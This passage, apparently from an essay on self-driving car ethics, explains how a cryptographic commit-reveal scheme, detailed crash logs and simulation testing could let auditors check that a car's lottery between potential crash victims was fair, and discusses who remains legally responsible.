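After a crash, the loser's family might reasonably doubt that the draw was honest. The result alone can't reassure them, since a rigged draw could pick the same person as a fair one. One interviewed expert wanted cars to log red-light violations, and a car that draws lots would need a much more detailed log.

Cryptography can make one draw checkable:

1. Before the car goes on the road, the manufacturer stores a secret number in it and gives the regulator the number's digital fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from the number, but nobody can work backwards.
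2. The car regularly downloads a random number that an independent body publishes.
3. In a dilemma, the software combines the two numbers with a counter of earlier draws, and calculates the order of the people from the result.
4. After the crash, the manufacturer reveals the secret number. An auditor checks it against the fingerprint and repeats the calculation.

The public number stops the manufacturer from choosing a favourable secret in advance, and the counter stops the software from drawing repeatedly until a favoured result comes up. A fixed rule must also determine who is person 1 and who is person 2, for instance by numbering them from left to right. Otherwise, the software could do the calculation correctly and then choose which person gets which number.

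This proves only that the arithmetic was right. The car might have left someone out of the draw or started it when there was still a way to stop. The log must therefore contain the sensor data, the paths the planner considered, the estimated risks and the limits in force at the time. These records would include pictures of injured people, so access to them would have to be restricted.

A rulebook can help explain a choice. Wongpiromsarn proves that whenever the chosen path does worse than another on one rule, it does better on some other rule that is not lower in rank, and she suggests using this to explain decisions to regulators. But the explanation depends heavily on how engineers word the rules, so two versions of the software could log different reasons for the same manoeuvre. When Chang and colleagues changed the way their software sorted nearby vehicles into front, left and right,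 only 23 of its preferences changed, but the rule that decided the preference changed in 251 cases.

Dilemmas are too rare for auditors to detect bias from real draws alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 bias, they would need about 200 draws. Even at one dilemma per 1.5 million miles, the highest rate Waymo's records allow, this would take about 300 million miles, more than its cars had driven by June 2026. Simulation is faster because an auditor can run the same scene thousands of times, swap the child and the adult, and check whether the risk stays with the position or follows the person. The images must be realistic, or the test will miss the gaps in detection.

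A correct log shows why the car hit one person rather than another, but it doesn't remove anybody's responsibility. A nurse who hands a task to a robot still has to make sure that the robot will respect the patient's rights, and a manufacturer likewise keeps its duties when a random number decides whom the car hits. If a law required the lottery, legislators would have to defend that decision, and the manufacturer would answer for carrying it out correctly. No German or EU law requires one, so for now a manufacturer that installed a lottery would have to defend both the decision to use it and the way it was carried out. Whoever chose the car's speed and route would still have to explain why the car ended up in a situation that required a draw.
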